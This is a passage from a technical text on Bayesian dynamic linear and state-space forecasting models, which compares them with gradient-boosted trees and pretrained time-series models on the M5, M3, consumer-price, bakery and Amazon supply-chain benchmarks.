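Without control series, the estimate is less precise after a year than after a month, because the level has had more time to move by itself. Good predictors are therefore more important here than in an ordinary forecast.

The difference measures the effect of the campaign only under several conditions:

- The campaign must not affect the control series. If it also brings visitors to a sister site that serves as a control, the forecast will be too high and the estimated effect too small.
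- The relation between the controls and the target must stay as it was before the campaign. Fixed coefficients assume this.
- Nothing else may affect the target alone at the same time, such as the rise in demand in the supermarket promotion example.

Using only data from before the campaign, a forecaster can pretend that it started at various earlier dates and check that the 95% intervals for its effect include zero about 95% of the time. This can reveal that the intervals are too narrow, but not that the real campaign affected a control series.

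Unemployment claims illustrate the first condition. If one state made its benefits more generous, claims in other states could serve as controls. Google searches for "unemployment office" in that state are the best predictor for a nowcast, but they could not serve as a control because news of the change would itself increase them.

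## Tests against machine learning and pretrained forecasters

The supermarket studies compared dynamic models only with one another, so they don't show whether a retailer would do better with machine learning. Few large public tests include a DLM, but several include a closely related model. The best known of these tests is the M5 competition of 2020.

### Walmart's daily sales: the M5 competition

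*The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes a contest in which 5,507 teams forecast daily unit sales at Walmart for the next 28 days. The data covered 3,049 products in ten stores over more than five years, with prices and a calendar of events. Adding up the product series by department, store, state and other groupings gave 42,840 series on 12 levels.

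The score divides each series' root mean squared error by the typical size of its past day-to-day changes. It then weights the series by dollar sales and averages over the 12 levels. The winning team scored 0.520, so its errors were about half the size of a typical daily change.

The strongest benchmark was exponential smoothing. For each product in each store, software chose from a family of models with optional trend and seasonal components, rather than using the simple version from the rainfall case. Summing the product forecasts gave the totals. Of the 5,507 teams, 1,972 beat a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the latest value from the same point in the seasonal cycle, but only 415 beat exponential smoothing. The winner's error was 22.4% lower than exponential smoothing's.

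Hobor, Brčić and colleagues (2026) report in *Comparative analysis of modern machine learning models for retail sales forecasting* that combinations of LightGBM models outperformed the deep learning entries. LightGBM builds a forecast from many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. A single model can learn from thousands of products at once.

The gains varied widely across the 12 levels of aggregation. The top 50 teams beat exponential smoothing by an average of 40% on Walmart's total sales, but by only about 3% on single products, the level at which stores reorder. Noise in individual products largely cancels when sales are summed, but errors shared by all the product forecasts remain, so better handling of shared patterns helps most at the most aggregated levels.

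Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, adds that the winner had a lower squared error than exponential smoothing on only 58.5% of the series. On 19.3% of them, exponential smoothing beat all five prize winners. He suspects that Walmart's policy of steady low prices helped exponential smoothing, which cannot represent promotions. Methods that use promotions, including a DLM with price effects, would have a larger advantage at a chain that runs them often.

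The organizers learned the methods of only the winners and a few other teams, so the number of DLMs entered in this part of the competition and their rankings are unknown.

### A state-space model in the contest for distributions

In a parallel contest, described in *The M5 Uncertainty competition*, entrants forecast nine quantiles of each series, from 0.5% to 99.5%. The score used the same lopsided penalty described for the inflation quantiles. *Approach to Estimate Uncertainty Distributions of Walmart Sales* (2021) describes a state-space entry, related to the DLM, that came 6th of 909 overall and first for single products in single stores.

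According to Lokad, the supply chain software company whose team built the entry, the team estimated weekly, monthly and yearly patterns for groups of products in each store and removed them, along with the effects of empty shelves. They then simulated daily sales paths from a state-space model with only two parameters. Sales followed a negative binomial distribution, which is also the forecast distribution of the Poisson DGLM. Taking seasonal patterns from a group and simulating whole paths are both close to what Berry and West do. But neither account describes the model as Bayesian, so the result supports the structure of these models more than their method of estimation.

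Kolassa tested how well a suitable count distribution forecasts when its parameters stay constant. He fitted several distributions to each product's whole history and scored them on the same contest.

| Forecast for single products in single stores | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Past sales on the same weekday | 0.310 |
| All past sales | 0.312 |
| Negative binomial with extra zeros | 0.312 |
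| Poisson with extra zeros | 0.327 |
| Poisson | 0.360 |

Even the quantiles of past sales, with no model, were competitive with the top 50 entries at this level. The organizers' ARIMA benchmark appeared to do better, although it assumes normal errors. Kolassa suggests that tracking changes in sales over time may matter more than treating sales as whole numbers. The Lokad team's entry did both, which may be why it led at this level.

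A better score may also change few orders. Kolassa found that only 168 of 929 products at one European retailer could be ordered singly, and the most common pack held 12. If the shelf is empty, forecasts of 4 and 9 units both lead to an order of one such pack. Lokad similarly considers the leading M5 models practically equivalent, and thinks stock-outs and erratic delivery times matter far more than a few per cent difference in score.

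Seeger, Rangapuram and colleagues had tried a Bayesian version earlier at Amazon. In *Approximate Bayesian Inference in Linear State Space Models for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (2017), they approximate the posterior by running a Kalman smoother repeatedly, so computing time grows only in proportion to the length of the series. On large sets of real sales data, their method beat competing approaches for fast and medium sellers, but they do not claim the same for slow sellers, where zeros are most common.

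### A Bayesian trend model on older competition data

The M3 competition of 2000 used 3,003 yearly, quarterly, monthly and other series, many with only a few dozen observations. Long, Bergmeir and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Gibbs sampling for the local and global trend Bayesian exponential smoothing*, use them to test a Bayesian form of exponential smoothing. It forecasts the next value as

l_t + γl_t^ρ + λb_t,

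where l_t is the smoothed level and b_t the smoothed local slope. The middle term is a global trend, whose constants γ and ρ apply to the whole series. With ρ = 0 it adds a fixed amount at each step, and with ρ = 1 a fixed percentage. Values in between give growth faster than a straight line but slower than compound growth. If γ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, a series at 100 grows by 5 a step and a series at 400 by 10, so the growth rate falls from 5% to 2.5%. The gas model had to assume one extreme or the other when it took logarithms.

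The errors follow a Student t distribution whose spread can increase with the forecast value. Simulation estimates all the parameters, including the weights that update the level and slope. Those weights stay constant, so the model resembles a DLM whose gain has converged. It accounts for uncertainty about the weights but, unlike a DLM, treats the level as known given the weights.

The original version of the model achieved state-of-the-art accuracy in many forecasting tasks. Long and colleagues' revision is at least as accurate on the M3 data and runs about ten times faster. This is good evidence that a Bayesian trend model can compete with the best methods on short series, but weaker evidence for the standard DLM, because the model gets some of its flexibility from the global trend and the heavy tails. In the seasonal version, the researchers even dropped the local slope from the forecast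 because it brought no benefit. The M3 data had also been public for more than 20 years, so anyone designing a model had plenty of opportunity to tailor it to them.

### Amazon's comparison on US consumer prices

*Challenges in Achieving Explainability & Control with Supply Chain Forecasts* (Guha, Jang and Tambalotti, 2025) offers a more direct comparison. It tests Gotham, a Bayesian state-space model, on four segments of the US consumer price index. Guha, Jang and Tambalotti's team at Amazon uses Gotham in production to forecast total demand for supply chain planning. The model splits growth over the past year into a trend, a temporary cycle and one-off shocks. The trends of related series share common factors, each of which follows a random walk.

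The models it is compared with include Prophet, a widely used Bayesian model that adds up a trend, seasonal patterns and holiday effects but has no filter. The other three, Chronos, Moirai-MoE and TimesFM, are pretrained transformers, the type of neural network also used in language models. Their developers train them once on a large collection of time series, and a user can then apply them to a new series without fitting anything.

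The team made forecasts every quarter from 2011 (2012 according to a caption) to 2024, using data back to 1990 and default settings for every model. The table shows the mean absolute percentage error over horizons of up to six months.

| Model | Core (all items except food and energy) | Housing | Food and beverages | Apparel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gotham | 0.310 | 0.372 | 0.723 | 1.265 |
| Prophet | 0.319 | 0.360 | 0.911 | 1.920 |
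| Chronos | 0.395 | 0.463 | 0.772 | 1.396 |
| Moirai-MoE | 0.315 | 0.340 | 0.491 | 1.323 |
| TimesFM | 0.379 | 0.467 | 0.540 | 1.265 |

Averaged over the four segments, the error is 0.62 for Moirai-MoE, 0.66 for TimesFM, 0.67 for Gotham, 0.76 for Chronos and 0.88 for Prophet. Gotham was best or joint best in two segments, but its error for food was 47% higher than Moirai-MoE's. The study includes neither a naive forecast nor a significance test, so the small differences are weak evidence that one model is better than another. The pretrained models' training data may also have included these public price data, which would make the models look more accurate than they are, while Gotham was not designed for inflation.

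Guha and colleagues mainly argue that their planners avoid pretrained models because the forecasts are hard to explain, not because they are inaccurate. In April 2023, Gotham and Prophet forecast that core inflation would continue its recent trend, whereas the pretrained models forecast rises and dips with no obvious precedent, such as Moirai's sudden upturn six months ahead. A planner cannot tell from such a model whether the upturn is seasonal or a delayed effect of last year's prices. In the team's experience, when billions of dollars depend on a forecast, managers reject it if they cannot justify it.

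A state-space model also lets the forecaster add outside information as a synthetic observation, an invented data point with a stated variance. Suppose the model forecasts an inflation trend of 5% a year ahead, with a variance of 1, and economists in a survey expect 3%. If the forecaster gives the survey a variance of 0.25, the gain is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 and the trend moves to 5 − 0.8 × 2 = 3.4%. If the apparel trend has a covariance of 0.5 with the inflation trend, it falls by 0.5/1.25 × 2 = 0.8 points, although the survey did not cover apparel.

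Guha and colleagues did this with the real survey of early 2023, which expected core inflation of about 3% a year later. All the models had underestimated how fast inflation would fall, and the adjusted forecast came closer. But the team chose this single episode after the outcome was known, and the economists happened to be right. Unlike the widened priors in the Nile case, a synthetic observation makes the model more certain, so a confident but wrong survey would seriously harm the forecast. The claim about managers is based on the team's experience, not an experiment.

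### How large is the gain from pretraining?

Benchmarks covering many kinds of series now rank newer pretrained models. In *Against Time Series Foundation Models*, shakoist reports that the strongest models on one such benchmark, fev-bench, have errors 35 to 40% below those of a seasonal naive forecast. Shakoist, who has built forecasts at the Federal Reserve, Amazon and Stripe, finds this unimpressive for networks with up to hundreds of millions of parameters. Seasonal naive is also easy to beat. In the M5 competition, nearly five times as many teams beat it as beat exponential smoothing.

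The essay offers several reasons for doubt:

- Benchmark series are ones that somebody thought worth cleaning and publishing, so they are easier to forecast than most.
- The statistical rivals are usually ARIMA or exponential smoothing with automatic settings, not models that an expert built for the series. A DLM with carefully chosen components is therefore not among the methods that pretrained models have beaten there.
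- Part of the gain may come from avoiding absurd forecasts, such as growth of 10,000%, and not from finding subtle patterns. A trend whose slope returns to a long-run value, as in the gas case, gives some of the same protection.

Della Mura (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Foundation Models and Classical Methods*, forecast next-day sales of 48 products at a bakery in Linz. The study has no DLM, but it includes exponential smoothing and Prophet. Total absolute error was 24% of sales for the pretrained model Moirai-MoE, 25% for the median of the last four weeks, 26% for exponential smoothing and 27% for Prophet. Moirai-MoE's lead was statistically significant, and largest for products that were hard to forecast. For a bakery selling 1,000 items daily, its lead over the four-week median means about ten fewer items over- or under-baked a day.

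The strongest evidence against the sceptics comes from Amazon. *Forecasting with Factor-Augmented Time Series Foundation Models* (Jing, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compares four pretrained models with a Bayesian factor model built from familiar parts: a local linear trend whose slope returns to a mean, yearly waves, weekday effects and event effects, some of which drift. The 155 daily supply chain series, made up of four broad totals and 151 detailed breakdowns of them, cover 3,006 days. The team forecast up to 298 days ahead from 17 dates about a month apart. Chronos-2, released in 2025, was the best pretrained model over the full range of horizons.

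| Mean absolute percentage error | Totals, up to 128 days | Totals, 129–298 days | Detailed, up to 128 days | Detailed, 129–298 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor model | 0.244 | 0.306 | 2.67 | 3.04 |
| Chronos-2, past values only | 0.338 | 0.403 | 1.55 | 1.85 |
| Chronos-2 with event dates | 0.302 | 0.380 | 1.54 | 1.80 |

The factor model was clearly better on the totals, where the team had tuned it carefully. On the detailed series, its error was 72% higher than Chronos-2's at the shorter horizons. Most of the other pretrained models also beat it there.

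Four series is a small sample, and forecasts of up to 298 days made a month apart overlap heavily. But the pattern held when the team applied the factor model, without retuning, to eight more datasets. The factor model beat Chronos-2 on the totals in seven of the eight, with or without event dates. On the detailed series it lost in all eight, with errors 35 to 85% higher at the shorter horizons. A structural model therefore seems worth using for the few series that are worth modelling individually. A company with thousands of small series and no time to tune priors would do better with a pretrained model.

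shakoist expects AI agents to remove this obstacle by building a small structural model for each problem. That has had little testing. Jing and colleagues did build a simple factor model for the M5 totals with the help of an AI coding assistant, and three of the four pretrained models beat it without any extra inputs. However, they had deliberately kept it basic.

### Planned prices, short histories, breaks and intervals

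DLMs should do best where the forecaster knows something about the future, and the Amazon data support this for events. Adding event dates to Chronos-2 lowered its error on the totals from 0.338 to 0.302 at horizons up to 128 days. Replacing the dates with the factor model's estimate of each event's effect, learned from past events, lowered the error further, to 0.262.

There is less evidence on planned prices. Hobor and colleagues forecast 46,841 daily series for hygiene products at a retailer in southeastern Europe, with planned prices and promotions as inputs. XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, had the lowest error. The study lists no DLM among its methods. Its test period was 26 weeks, but the tree models forecast only one day at a time, using actual sales up to the day before. The result is therefore of little use for judging forecasts for orders or prices that a chain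 must decide months ahead. Neural networks did no better when given the same daily updates.

Extra inputs can also fail to help. In the bakery study, weather and holiday data made Prophet's forecasts slightly worse for the typical product.

For short histories, the M3 results are the best evidence for Bayesian methods. shakoist describes a related case with 1.7 million series from one company. All of them cover the same few years, so a model with many parameters has far less to learn from than one would expect from 1.7 million series. The solution was to fit exponential smoothing to each series and pull its parameters towards a common average, much as a Bayesian would with a shared prior. shakoist calls the result accurate but gives no scores.

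Almost no studies have systematically tested these forecasters on sudden breaks. In the inflation episode of 2023, neither the state-space model nor the pretrained models predicted how fast inflation would change. BSTS outperformed the other models when unemployment claims jumped in March 2020, but because it used search data, not because of how it handles breaks.

On intervals, pretrained models do better than one might expect. The table gives the coverage of their 80% intervals in Jing and colleagues' test.

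| Model, past values only | Coverage, totals | Coverage, detailed series |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 83% | 79% |
| Moirai | 91% | 85% |
| ApolloPFN | 95% | 89% |
| TabPFN-TS | 97% | 92% |

The coverage of Chronos-2's intervals was close to the stated probability without tuning, whereas Berry and West had to choose a random effect for item B to achieve this. The other three gave intervals that were too wide. The study does not report coverage for the factor model, so it does not show which approach gives better intervals.

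### Using a DLM together with a pretrained model

The synthesis of inflation forecasts used a DLM to combine other models. Jing and colleagues work in the opposite direction and feed the components of their factor model to a pretrained one. They try two versions:

1. The pretrained model forecasts the series itself, with the factor model's trend, seasonal and event components as extra inputs.
2. It forecasts the factor model's errors, with or without those inputs, and the team adds the result to the factor model's forecast.

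| Mean absolute percentage error | Totals, up to 128 days | Totals, 129–298 days | Detailed, up to 128 days | Detailed, 129–298 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor model | 0.244 | 0.306 | 2.67 | 3.04 |
| Chronos-2 with components as inputs | 0.244 | 0.298 | 1.46 | 1.74 |
| Chronos-2 correcting the factor model's errors, with components | 0.231 | 0.290 | 1.50 | 1.82 |

Correcting the factor model's errors worked best on the totals, where that model was already good. On the detailed series, passing on the components alone worked better, because the factor model sometimes made large errors that the correction could not undo. Moirai, one of the four pretrained models, did worse with the components as inputs, though correcting the factor model's errors still improved its forecasts of the totals.

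The method does not need a factor model for every series. For the 139 most detailed series, using components from only the top-level total lowered Chronos-2's error at shorter horizons from 1.66 to 1.57, as much as using components from all levels did. The supermarket models pass a shared weekly pattern down to individual items for the same reason.

The factor model for the M5 totals did poorly on its own, scoring 0.743 against 0.529 for Chronos-2 with event dates, but combining the two gave a better score of 0.440. The test covers only one 28-day period, which the competition used for its public leaderboard and not for its final ranking. The team left out the single-product series, in which more than half the values are zero, because neither kind of model suited them. As a result, no one has compared the count models from the supermarket case with pretrained models on these data.

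The way the models are combined affects how well a planner can adjust the forecast, as well as its accuracy. When Jing and colleagues raised the trend by hand, the version that corrects errors followed the change closely, but the version that takes components as inputs flattened it because Chronos-2 applied its own learned patterns to the new trend. A planner who needs to see the effect of an assumption would choose error correction, even on detailed series where it is less accurate. Error correction has no valid forecast intervals yet, because the factor model's forecast and its errors are not independent and nobody has worked out how to combine the two sources of uncertainty.

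*Cross Sectional State Space Forecasting with Partial Pooling*, another Amazon design, uses a neural network to learn the parameters of a state-space model from many series at once. It is hard to explain how the network arrives at those parameters, but both the parameters and the forecasts they produce have a business meaning.
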